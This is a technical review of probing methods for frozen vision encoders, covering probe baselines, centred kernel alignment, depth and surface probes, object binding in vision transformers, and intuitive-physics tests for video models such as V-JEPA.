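Researchers also probe frozen encoders for the distance to each surface in a scene and the direction it faces. The score depends on the probe and the test images as well as the encoder, so it means little without a comparison.

### Controls for a probe

Let $f$ be a frozen encoder, $y_i$ the true value of some property for image $x_i$, and $G$ the set of functions allowed as probes. Training the probe means finding

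$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_i \ell\big(g(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

while $f$ stays fixed. For a linear probe, $G$ contains only functions of the form $g(h) = \beta^\top h + b$. The researcher measures the probe's error $E$ on new images and compares it with the error $E_0$ of a trivial rule that ignores the encoder:

$$S = 1 - \frac{E}{E_0}$$

The usual baseline for a probe is to guess the overall average, but this is too easy to beat when the probe predicts depth. The bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows nearby floor, and a vision transformer's tokens include information about their position from the start. A probe can therefore learn the average depth at each position even if the encoder has kept no other information about the image. Suppose that guessing the overall average gives a squared error of 1.0, guessing the average for each position gives 0.6, and the probe reaches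 0.5. The probe's error is half that of the first baseline, but only a sixth lower than that of the second.

An untrained copy of the network gives another baseline, one that no trained encoder beat in Kakati's experiment with particle showers.

Probe size matters too, since a large enough probe could compute depth from raw pixels by itself. Linear probes limit this risk, but El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, argue against using them for geometry. They see no reason why an encoder should store depth in linear form or in a single layer. Their probe is a small convolutional network that combines features from several encoder layers, so it is more likely than a linear probe to compute depth itself.

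Comparing layers raises a similar problem, because a probe on two layers has twice as many inputs as a probe on one. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) controlled for this by also testing a probe on two copies of the last layer. If adding a different layer helps but duplicating the last one doesn't, the gain comes from information in the added layer.

### Centred kernel alignment

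Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two representations without reference to any particular property. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Put the two encoders' representations of the same $n$ images in the rows of $X$ and $Y$. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then hold the dot products between every pair of images. With $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts the averages,

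$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle_F}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\, \lVert HLH\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities. It runs from 0 to 1 and can compare encoders with different numbers of dimensions. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA correctly matches the layers of identical networks trained from different starting weights, where several older measures fail.

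Four photographs show a fox nearby, a fox far away, a lorry nearby and a lorry far away. Encoder A records only the class, as 1, 1, −1, −1, and encoder B records only the distance, as 1, −1, 1, −1. Their CKA is 0. Encoder C records both numbers and has a CKA of 0.71 with A. Encoder D also records both but triples the class number, and its CKA with A is 0.99.

By CKA, D is almost identical to an encoder that has no information about distance, even though D contains the distance as exactly as C does. Rotation and overall scaling don't change CKA, but stretching individual directions does, so the directions with the most variance dominate the score. A linear probe can undo such stretching, so it can read exactly the same information from C and D, though their CKA is only 0.78.

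CKA can also be far too high when there are few images. For two unrelated sets of random $p$-dimensional vectors computed from $n$ images, the formula gives about $p/(p+n)$, which is 0.96 for 768 dimensions and 32 images. This happens because each image is similar to itself in both tables, and these diagonal entries outweigh the rest when there are few images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about this bias. Shekhar and colleagues computed CKA in batches of 32 images, but they used an unbiased version that sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the remaining terms.

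### Where reconstruction and joint embedding diverge

Shekhar and colleagues compared three models from 2021, MAE, DINO and MoCo-v3. MoCo-v3 contrasts views as SimCLR does but adds a slow-moving second encoder. All three were Base vision transformers trained on ImageNet. DINO and MoCo-v3 had very similar representations until the last three of their twelve blocks, while MAE differed from both from early on. The first quarter of MAE's layers resembled the first half of the other two models, and its remaining layers resembled their second half. The differences were largest in the attention and normalisation layers and smaller in the fully connected ones.

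Masking doesn't explain the difference, because MSN also hides patches but learns by making views agree, and its representations were closer to those of DINO and MoCo-v3 than to MAE's. For joint embedding, architecture mattered less than the objective. A convolutional network and a transformer both trained with joint embedding had more similar representations than two transformers trained with different objectives. The evidence was weaker for reconstruction, since at similar depths MAE was about as similar to a joint-embedding transformer as to a convolutional network trained by reconstruction.

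The recipes still differed in their augmentations as well as their targets. DINO and MoCo-v3 trained on recoloured, blurred and mirrored views, while the listed recipe for MAE used only cropping. To visualise the effect, Shekhar and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate images from each encoder's output. Animals in the images generated from MAE always faced the same way as in the original, while those generated from DINO or MoCo-v3 faced either way. The augmentations are the likely cause, because training an encoder to give mirrored views similar outputs rewards it for discarding which way an animal faces.

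Linear probes also found class information in different places. These are the ImageNet accuracies, in percent, for probes on the class token:

| Layers given to the probe | DINO | MoCo-v3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 77.8 | 76.3 | 67.7 |
| Last and best other | 78.0 | 76.6 | 69.5 |
| All | 77.2 | 75.8 | 70.1 |

A second copy of MAE's last layer gave no comparable gain, so its earlier layers contain class information that the last one lacks or holds in a less accessible form. A three-layer nonlinear probe on the last layer alone gained 1.3 points. Even so, MAE stayed well behind. MAE's class token has no direct role in training; Kaiming He and colleagues added it only for later classifiers to use. They found that averaging the other tokens works about as well, so the choice of token probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

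MAE did better at locating objects. With the encoders frozen, its detection score was 30.3, compared with 28.8 for MoCo-v3 and 32.6 for DINO. DINO led because its recipe included small crops, and without them it scored 30.0. MAE beat both MoCo-v3 and this version of DINO on small objects but trailed them on large ones.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet labels made MAE's representations resemble those of a MoCo-v3 model that had not been fine-tuned. The attention layers, which had been among the most different, became some of the most similar. Adding earlier layers to the probe no longer helped, and the representation no longer encoded which way an animal faced. The weights of MAE's attention layers also moved more directly to their final values than those of the other two models. Much of the class information therefore seems to have been present before fine-tuning, which gathered it into the last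 layer.

### Eight tasks between edges and categories

Recognition tests don't measure most of what the theory predicts reconstruction should retain, such as the layout of surfaces. *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Marks and Cheng, 2024) tested 22 self-supervised encoders, all trained on ImageNet, on eight tasks that don't require naming anything. One task is separating objects from background. Four are estimating depth and surface direction, each for single objects and for whole scenes. Two are matching points between views, again for objects and scenes, and the last is judging which of two images is more like a third.

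Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on these tasks, but the strength of this relationship varied by task. ImageNet accuracy explained 70% of the variance between models in object segmentation ($R^2 = 0.70$), but much less in estimating the orientation of surfaces in scenes. By comparison, accuracy on one recognition dataset predicted accuracy on another very well.

Seventeen of the 22 encoders were ResNet-50s, and architecture had a large effect. Switching MoCo-v3 from a ResNet-50 to a transformer raised its scene depth score from 75.6% to 80.1%. The five transformers therefore give the fairest comparison of objectives:

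| Model | Object segmentation | Scene depth | Scene surface direction | Scene matching | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 74.0 | 79.4 | 48.4 | 24.4 | 89.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 49.6 | 25.0 | 86.9 |
| iBOT | 75.7 | 81.3 | 52.0 | 20.0 | 89.3 |
| MAE | 65.8 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 6.6 | 82.9 |
| MaskFeat | 70.3 | 80.4 | 53.6 | 27.9 | 75.7 |

The depth column gives the percentage of pixels where the larger of the predicted and true depths is less than 1.25 times the smaller. The surface column gives the percentage of pixels with an angular error below 11.25 degrees. The matching column gives the percentage of matches within 5 pixels of the correct point.

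MAE and MaskFeat were the models that did well on some tasks and badly on others. MAE becomes a strong classifier after fine-tuning, but its scene depth score was the lowest of all 22 encoders, below even that of an early method that learned by rearranging shuffled image pieces. MaskFeat was the best on scene surfaces and scene matching, but its recognition accuracy was modest and it did badly on image similarity.

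Both models hide patches and predict what is missing, and Xuweiyi Chen and colleagues describe their training as similar. The main difference is the target. MaskFeat predicts a histogram of oriented gradients, which records the strength of edges in each direction within a small cell but not absolute brightness. This fits the linear theory, where large, smooth variations in brightness dominate a pixel loss. A target without those variations should leave more of the encoder's capacity for edges and surface boundaries.

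Xuweiyi Chen and colleagues conclude that generative training tends to produce the best encoders for these tasks. Their generative category is doubtful, because it includes iBOT, which predicts a teacher's representations, while the one model in the study that predicts pixels did worst among the transformers on four of the five measures above.

They also report that, among seven contrastive and related methods, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did worse on depth and surfaces. The ResNet-50 versions of these methods all scored between 75.1% and 77.1% on scene depth, so the trend depends on small differences.

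MAE appears to encode some information about three-dimensional layout despite its low depth scores. *ImageNet3D* (2024) used linear probes to estimate object orientation and found DINOv2 the most accurate, followed by MAE and then DINO. Retaining the difference between left and right may have helped MAE. Pixio also predicts pixels but does well on depth, which suggests that MAE's weakness on depth comes partly from aspects of its recipe other than pixel prediction.

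### Depth and surfaces in a single view

El Banani and colleagues tested a wider range of models, including CLIP and Stable Diffusion, trained on different datasets. For rooms, their probe divides depths from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins, estimates a probability for each bin, and takes the weighted average. For single objects, probes trained to predict depth in metres learned little beyond an object's average distance, so the researchers rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 to 1.

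These are the results for a selection of models, with the same accuracy measures as before:

| Model | Training | Room depth | Room surfaces | Object depth | Object surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation with masking | 93.4 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 47.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | Denoising, with captions | 82.6 | 58.3 | 51.9 | 40.3 |
| DeiT III | Labels | 86.9 | 39.6 | 59.7 | 26.9 |
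| DINO | Self-distillation | 80.4 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 39.6 |
| MAE | Masked reconstruction | 67.9 | 44.6 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| CLIP | Captions | 52.1 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

The depth maps from DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion included details such as chair legs and a cow's ear. The maps from CLIP and MAE were blurry and seemed to reflect mainly general expectations, such as the floor being close. The depth results don't include an untrained network or a baseline that used only position. The position baseline would have shown how much of CLIP's 52.1% came from those expectations.

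Stable Diffusion's denoising objective doesn't include depth, yet its internal representations encode visible surfaces well, especially the direction they face. These representations came from the part of the network that builds up the image, with an empty caption and almost no added noise. Low noise worked best. DeiT III, which was trained on labels, scored higher on depth, so Stable Diffusion isn't unusual in encoding it.

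The evidence is mixed on whether training on captions caused CLIP's poor result. The training data probably did not cause it, since CLIP scored almost the same when trained on LAION, a public collection that Stable Diffusion also learned from. But replacing the transformer encoder with a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, raised the room depth score of LAION-trained CLIP from 52.5% to 78.1%. The same change lowered the score for label-trained models from 86.9% to 80.2%. El Banani and colleagues suspect the objective, but conclude that neither it nor the architecture determines the outcome by itself.

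DINOv2's lead has a similar problem, because the collections that guided the choice of its training images included NYUv2, which supplied the rooms in this test. Data alone can change the score considerably. iBOT's Large model rose from 85.1% to 91.1% when its training set grew from the common version of ImageNet to the full collection of about 22,000 classes, with the objective unchanged. DINOv2's Large model reached 94.8%.

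DeiT III was trained only to assign labels to images, yet a probe can accurately recover depth from it. Without an ablation, the probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses depth to choose a label, for example to tell a toy car from a real one, or whether depth is a by-product that never affects the label.

A network may use a property even if it gets a lower score on a probe for it. MiDaS, a network trained to estimate depth, must represent depth in some form, but its encoder scored only 78.7% on rooms, below DINO. Part of the shortfall may be because MiDaS learned relative depth, while the room probe had to predict depth in metres.

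### Matching across views, and the best layer

An encoder can capture the surfaces in one photograph well and still represent the same surface differently when the camera moves. El Banani and colleagues tested for this without training a probe. They matched each point in one photograph to the point with the most similar representation in another, kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches, and checked them against the true geometry.

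Most models matched the two views well when the viewpoints were close and poorly when they were far apart. On objects, Stable Diffusion was among the best at small angles but among the worst at large ones. This may be because its representation combines the type of part with its position in the picture. When two views of a chair were far apart, it usually matched a leg to a leg, but often to the wrong one. Scores for depth and surface direction were strongly correlated across models (above 0.82), but were much less closely related to matching at wide angles.

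The researchers repeated the test on rooms at four depths in each network. These are the percentages of correct matches for viewpoints less than 15 degrees apart:

| Base model | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 25.4 | 47.1 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| DINO | 14.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 45.0 |
| DeiT III | 17.6 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 20.7 |
| CLIP | 10.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
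| MAE | 3.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 12.5 |

This pattern broadly matches the training objectives. A label or caption describes the whole image, so the later layers of DeiT III and CLIP can discard the differences between neighbouring points that matching depends on. MAE must predict pixels at particular positions, and its matches improve all the way to the last layer. Class information follows a different order, with MAE's earlier layers adding to what its last layer provides. The best layer depends on both the property and the objective, so testing every model at its last layer would favour some objectives over others.

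The best layer can change with the difficulty of the task. When viewpoints were more than 60 degrees apart, 11.2% of DINOv2's matches were correct using its last layer, its best, compared with 8.4% using the layer halfway through the network. Fine local detail probably helps when two views are nearly the same, while matching across wide angles depends more on recognising the part.

More recent work has questioned whether depth and matching are the right tests. *Feat2GS* (2024) points out that these tests ignore texture and require three-dimensional measurements as ground truth. Its probe converts an encoder's output into small coloured blobs, known as 3D Gaussians, and scores how well they reproduce the scene from a new viewpoint. The blobs' positions and shapes are separate from their colours, so researchers can assess geometry and texture independently. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation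 Models Encode?* (2025) extends probing to video models and estimates three-dimensional properties directly. It reports that depth and consistency across views are not necessarily the best measures for comparing model families, so the rankings of image encoders may not carry over to video generators.

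## Which image patches belong to the same object

A photograph of two zebras contains two heads and eight legs. A network could detect all these parts without representing which legs go with which head. Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects binding, and how the brain does it remains an open question. Vision models often bind features incorrectly in crowded scenes. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) cites a model that mixed up the contents of two neighbouring cells in a grid of shapes and described one cell as "a triangle with an X inside". The model made far fewer such errors when it received each cell as a separate image.

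Depth and surface direction are properties of a single point, so a probe can read them from one patch token. Binding concerns pairs of patches. Most objects cover many patches, so a vision transformer can group an object only by relating tokens to each other, and tokens exchange information only through self-attention. An attention layer scores every pair of tokens $h_i$ and $h_j$ with learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$:

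$$q_i^\top k_j = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$$

Training could make the attention score between two patches high when they belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a signal of whether two tokens belong to the same object, which they named IsSameObject. They also proved that attention treats two identical patches identically unless their position vectors differ, so a transformer can tell two identical cars apart only by their locations.

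### The IsSameObject probes

Li and colleagues froze several encoders and trained probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They divided each image into 1,369 patches, sampled 64 at a time, and trained the probes to judge whether each pair came from the same object. For two tokens $x$ and $y$, with $\sigma$ converting a score to a probability, three of the probes are

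$$\text{linear: } \sigma\big(w^\top x + w^\top y + b\big)$$

$$\text{diagonal quadratic: } \sigma\Big(\sum_m w_m x_m y_m + b\Big)$$

$$\text{quadratic: } \sigma\big(x^\top W y + b\big), \quad W = W^\top.$$

The diagonal probe multiplies each dimension of one token only by the same dimension of the other, while the full quadratic probe can multiply it by any dimension of the other. Another kind of probe classifies each patch separately, then compares the two patches' class probabilities, $p$ and $q$, using the score $\sum_c p_c q_c$. One version classifies patches by object class, such as "car", and another by individual object.

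A small example shows why multiplication matters. Suppose each token is a single number, 1 for object A and −1 for object B. Before applying $\sigma$, the linear probe gives the two same-object pairs scores of $2w+b$ and $-2w+b$, and gives the mixed pair a score of $b$. The mixed pair's score is always halfway between the other two, so the probe can't rank it below both. The product $xy$ is 1 for both same-object pairs and −1 for the mixed pair, which separates them.

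On DINOv2's Large model, the quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward. It beat the diagonal probe, which suggests that the signal is spread across combinations of dimensions. It also beat the class probe, so the tokens contain information beyond object category. Li and colleagues take the quadratic probe's lead over the individual-object probe as evidence that the model compares patches directly instead of first assigning each one to a particular object.

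This evidence for a pairwise code should be interpreted carefully. The linear probe would fail even if every token stored a label for its object, as in the example. The individual-object probe also had a harder training task, because "object 3" has no fixed meaning across photographs. The quadratic probe projects each token onto a set of directions and compares the two results to determine whether the patches belong together, so each token carries its own part of the signal.

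### Differences between training objectives

Always answering "different object" would be correct for 72.6% of the pairs. These are the best results for the Large models:

| Model | Best accuracy (%) | Gain over baseline (points) | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 11.6 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 10.3 | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 3.7 | 0.13 |

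MAE's accuracy peaked near the input and stayed close to the baseline throughout the network. A rule with one learned threshold on the distance between patch embeddings reached 77.2%, slightly more than MAE's best. Model size doesn't explain DINOv2's lead, since its Small version reached 86.7%.

Li and colleagues argue that binding comes from the training objectives. DINO's loss rewards features that stay consistent across different views of the same objects. Class labels identify the main object in an image, and captions can name several objects. MAE's pixel loss provides none of these signals.

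### Separating features from binding

To study the signal further, Li and colleagues assume that each token is the sum of a feature part and a binding part:

$$h(x_t) = f(x_t) + b(x_t)$$

The feature part of a token describes its patch's appearance and context, and the binding part indicates which other patches that patch belongs with. If an image contains two identical cars, A and B, subtracting the token for a patch of B from the token for the matching patch of A should nearly cancel the feature parts, leaving the difference between the binding parts, $b(A_i) - b(B_i)$.

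The researchers took four identical red cars and subtracted the first car's tokens from those of each of the others. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, along only three principal directions. However, the cars differed only in position, so these directions may encode location as much as object identity. The researchers' method counts any difference in position as part of the binding signal.

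In DINOv2's middle layers, the quadratic probe distinguished identical cars. In later layers it increasingly grouped them together, and a separate probe read each patch's position less accurately. The later layers may be discarding information about location in favour of information about category.

Ordinary photographs rarely contain identical objects, so Li and colleagues used the probe's matrix $W$ to estimate each token's binding part. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they randomly shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. Each patch kept its own features but could receive the binding part of a patch from another object. The segmentation scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. A higher DINO loss means a worse match between views.

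| Share of binding parts shuffled | Class segmentation | Object segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

Full shuffling lowered the object segmentation score by about 20% and the class segmentation score by about 11%. This pattern is expected if the shuffled signal helps separate individual objects. In the opposite experiment, the researchers replaced each patch's binding part with the average for its true object. Object segmentation rose to 37.0, while class segmentation fell slightly to 43.6. A half-strength replacement improved both scores.

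Unlike a probe's accuracy alone, these ablations provide evidence that the network uses this information. The increase in the DINO loss is the most direct evidence, because it shows that the network's own later computations depended on what was shuffled. For segmentation, the researchers retrained the final classifier after each change, so the segmentation scores mainly show what information was still available to that classifier.

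It is less certain that binding itself was responsible. The matrix $W$ may also pick out class or texture, and Li and colleagues don't report shuffling a random part of the token, similar in size, for comparison. They also left out DINOv2's patch-level loss, so the experiment tests only the image-level part of DINOv2's objective. They acknowledge that the clean split into features and binding is an assumption, and don't claim to have shown that binding improves performance on later tasks.

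### Testing the explanation

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because these models also differ in their training data. DINOv2 also processed each test image whole, while the other models processed it as several smaller crops. Patches in different crops couldn't interact, which may have increased DINOv2's lead. But the crops don't explain why MAE did worse than CLIP and the supervised model.

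Masking isn't a good explanation for MAE's low score either, because DINOv2 masks patches too. If the objective causes the gap, MAE's pixel target is a more likely reason.

However, the ADE20K test may favour models that are good at recognising categories. Sabri and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test in *Objects as Addresses*, and only 1.0% of the pairs in their reconstruction came from two objects of the same category. A model could therefore do well by distinguishing a car from a road, even if it could not distinguish one car from another.

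In a stricter test, every pair of patches came from either one object or two objects of the same category. The distance and direction between patches were also matched across the two kinds of pair, so that nearness couldn't reveal whether a pair shared an object. Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-object pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

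Sabri and colleagues measured how similar the tokens were and how strongly patches attended to each other, without training a probe. They chose the best layer or attention head on a small set of images, then tested it on 1,414 others from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. These are the results for some of the Base models:

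| Model | Token similarity | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.765 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.746 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.738 |
| Supervised | 0.594 | 0.625 |
| DINO | 0.586 | 0.608 |

MAE tied for the best attention score, while the supervised model, which had done well in the earlier test, was near the bottom. DINO did worst, even though its objective rewards agreement between views, which Li and colleagues gave as the reason for DINOv2's success. DINO and MAE both learned from ImageNet, so dataset size can't explain the difference between their scores. Predicting hidden patches may teach a model to separate neighbouring objects, since identifying which animal a hidden leg belongs to makes the leg easier to fill in. But masking isn't necessary for a good score, since CLIP also scored well without it.

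Other results also suggest that MAE represents individual objects better than the ADE20K probe indicated. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (Geusen and Konukoglu, 2026) compares models trained on the same COCO images. On same-class pairs from ADE20K, MAE had an AUC of 0.836 and LeJEPA, trained on whole images, had 0.801. MAE trained for 2,000 passes and LeJEPA for 300, so the objective may not account for the whole difference. DINOv2, which had a much larger training set, scored 0.833.

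*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that similarities between patches in MAE followed object outlines better than those in DINO, but not as well as those in DINOv2.

The scale of MAE's features may have made them harder to probe. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports that standardising features, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, greatly improved segmentation scores for pixel-reconstruction models but made little difference to most others. Li and colleagues don't describe standardising features. Their result is good evidence that their probe couldn't easily extract object membership from MAE's tokens, but weak evidence that MAE can't separate objects.

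### Binding and distance

High accuracy could also hide a failure to connect distant parts of an object. In Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, the probability that a probe assigns two patches to the same object falls as they get farther apart, even when both really are on that object. Singal fits the decline with

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

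where $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and $c$ is the floor it approaches at long distances. For DINOv3 on COCO, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. The fitted $\lambda$ was about 5.5, so the part that depends on distance shrank to 37% of its size with every 5.5 patches. The floor was about 0.43.

On ADE20K, the curves were similar for objects of different sizes, so distance seemed to matter more than size. This explains why the probe did worse on large objects, which contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. Its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects covering 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those covering at least 64.

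The decline appeared with linear, quadratic and small neural-network probes. The linear probe used element-wise products to avoid the problem in the toy example. Singal concludes that the decline is a property of the representation, but the way the probes were trained could also explain it. Singal balanced the number of same-object and different-object pairs but doesn't describe matching their distances. Since patches of the same object are usually closer together, any probe that can read position could learn to classify distant pairs as different objects. In Sabri and colleagues' COCO images, nearness alone gave an AUC of 0.79 before they matched the distances.

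The floor is also hard to interpret by itself. With balanced training pairs, a probe with no information should not score pairs below 0.5, so 0.43 is not evidence that distant patches remain bound. To show that they do, distant patches on the same object would have to score higher than patches on different objects at the same distance, but the decay curves don't include different-object pairs.

Singal associates the floor with object class, and the evidence for a class effect is stronger. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at recognising that two patches belonged to different objects when the objects were of the same class. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching for distance and 13.1 after matching for size. A simple similarity rule had a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The probe therefore seems to combine class information with whatever information it has about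 individual objects. It also grouped a part with its whole, such as a mug's handle with the mug, as reliably as it grouped two patches from the whole.

Partly hidden objects initially appeared to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but they also tended to be larger and closer to the centre. After Singal matched the objects for size, the difference was almost zero (0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2).

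Huang and colleagues did find an effect of occlusion, but they were testing whether DINOv2 represented which colours went with which shapes in computer-generated scenes. As they lowered the camera and objects covered more of each other, the share of this binding information that a probe could recover fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Their probe used the class token and the average of the patch tokens, so it couldn't compare individual patches. In a separate test with simple coloured shapes, the full set of patch tokens contained about 92% of the binding information, while a probe could recover less than half from the class token. Occlusion could therefore make an image-level summary less accurate without weakening the links between visible patches.

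Singal's paper is a single-author preprint, and it tested models other than DINOv2 and DINOv3 at only one layer and with one probe each. CLIP showed a similar decline with distance, but MAE's AUC was only 0.54, too low to measure a decline. This is surprising because MAE needs position information to reconstruct pixels, and distance alone should help identify same-object pairs. The probe may not have used MAE's features well.

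### Object knowledge or local coherence

A decline with distance does not by itself show that the encoder links only nearby, similar patches and has no representation of the whole object, because distance can also affect grouping in people, who do recognise whole objects. Adeli and colleagues asked 72 students whether two dots in a photograph were on the same object. When they were, students took longer to answer if the dots were farther apart. Distance had little effect when the dots were on different objects. The researchers suggest that attention spreads through an object from the first dot. However, distance changed the speed of the students' correct answers, whereas in Singal's experiment it changed the answers themselves.

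Vision transformers use local cues. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained quadratic probes on images containing two identical blobs, so the probes couldn't tell the blobs apart by colour or shape. The probes did better when each blob's outline was continuous than when the researchers rotated or rearranged its patches. Accuracy on the scrambled images was still far above the 50.1% baseline, so continuity was only one of the cues. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded when an outline continued from one patch to the next. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often reduced the probes' accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones.

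Local continuity and nearness don't easily explain the strongest results from Sabri and colleagues. For each patch, they calculated the average location that an attention head reads from, which they call its address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$. In one late DINOv2 head, different parts of the same person tended to have similar addresses, even though a head and a torso look different. The addresses distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity, after matching for distance and direction.

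Identical copies of a zebra had different addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the stationary copy's address moved by about 1. The address therefore follows an individual object. It is still a location, which is consistent with the proof that a transformer needs position to distinguish identical patches. The different addresses also show that a late layer can distinguish identical objects even when the quadratic probe no longer can.

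Sabri and colleagues then tested whether they could redirect this head. In 215 photographs containing several people, they replaced the part of a query that specifies where to read, for a patch on person A, with the same part from a patch on person B. On average, the head's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to 0.22, so it now attended more to B. Random changes of the same size that left this part of the query intact had almost no effect. The same edit made the selected head attend more to B than to A in six of the seven other Base models, including MAE. In DINOv2, two later heads that also distinguish individuals shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A, so the edit changed where one head read without changing which person the rest of the network associated with the patch.

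## What prediction over time teaches about motion and physics

A photograph can show which patches belong to one animal, but not what happens to the animal after it walks behind a tree. In a video it usually comes out on the other side, so a network that predicts missing parts of videos can lower its loss by keeping track of objects that are out of view. Researchers have looked for this kind of knowledge by comparing the network's prediction errors on possible and impossible events, and by training probes on its representations. The two methods give conflicting results for networks trained on pixels.

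### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them two matched scenes, one physically impossible, and timing how long they look at each. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, it probably went against their expectations. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) draws on this work to build a benchmark of simulated videos for artificial systems.

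For a network that predicts video, the prediction error takes the place of looking time, and researchers call it surprise. V-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden regions, can take the test without further training. Its encoder $E$ receives $C$ frames, and its predictor $P$ estimates the representation of the next $M$. The target encoder $\bar E$ processes all the frames, and the test keeps only its vectors for the last $M$:

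$$S_t = \lVert P(E(x_{t:t+C})) - \bar E(x_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1$$

The window then moves two frames forward and the calculation repeats. The video's score is the average or the maximum of $S_t$.

In an object-permanence trial, a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen drops. The ball is still there in the possible video and gone in the impossible one. The two videos are identical until the screen drops, so the network's surprise is the same up to that point. Suppose its surprise over five successive windows is 0.55, 0.56, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55 for the possible video, and 0.55, 0.56, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.55 for the impossible one. The averages are 0.558 and 0.572. The network gets this pair right because the impossible video has the higher average.

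A network might have larger errors on some pictures regardless of what came before, so the benchmark includes a second pair in which no ball rolls behind the screen. In this pair, the empty stage is possible and the ball's sudden appearance is impossible. A network whose error is always larger when a ball is visible would get the first pair wrong and the second right, scoring 50%, which is chance.

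### V-JEPA's results

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran the test on three benchmarks in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Like IntPhys, GRASP is simulated, but it covers more physical principles. InfLevel uses real footage. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance on IntPhys.

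For comparison, the researchers tested VideoMAE-v2, which also fills in hidden regions of video but predicts their pixels. They also showed the pairs to two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked which video was impossible. All three scored only slightly above untrained networks. The language models had a different task because they had to answer in words. Gemini did not choose a video in 10 to 15% of cases, which counted as errors.

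V-JEPA's performance varied with the physical principle being tested. Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of the Large model and compared them with 20 untrained networks. On IntPhys, the trained copies averaged between 84% and 86% on object permanence, continuity of movement and constancy of shape. On GRASP, they reached 98% on support (an object pushed off a platform should fall), but they were not significantly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions. The untrained networks scored 58% on support, so some GRASP videos contain cues unrelated to learned physics.

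On InfLevel, V-JEPA showed a clear gain only on object permanence. The gravity and solidity tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a container has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds at a time, so its input no longer includes that clip when the object drops.

The GRASP and InfLevel scores show V-JEPA at its best, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy on each principle. They did the same for the other models. V-JEPA still scored above chance when they used one fixed number of context frames. On IntPhys, they avoided the choice by taking the lowest surprise over all context lengths at each starting frame. This also removes spikes in surprise caused by possible but unpredictable events, such as a new object entering the scene.

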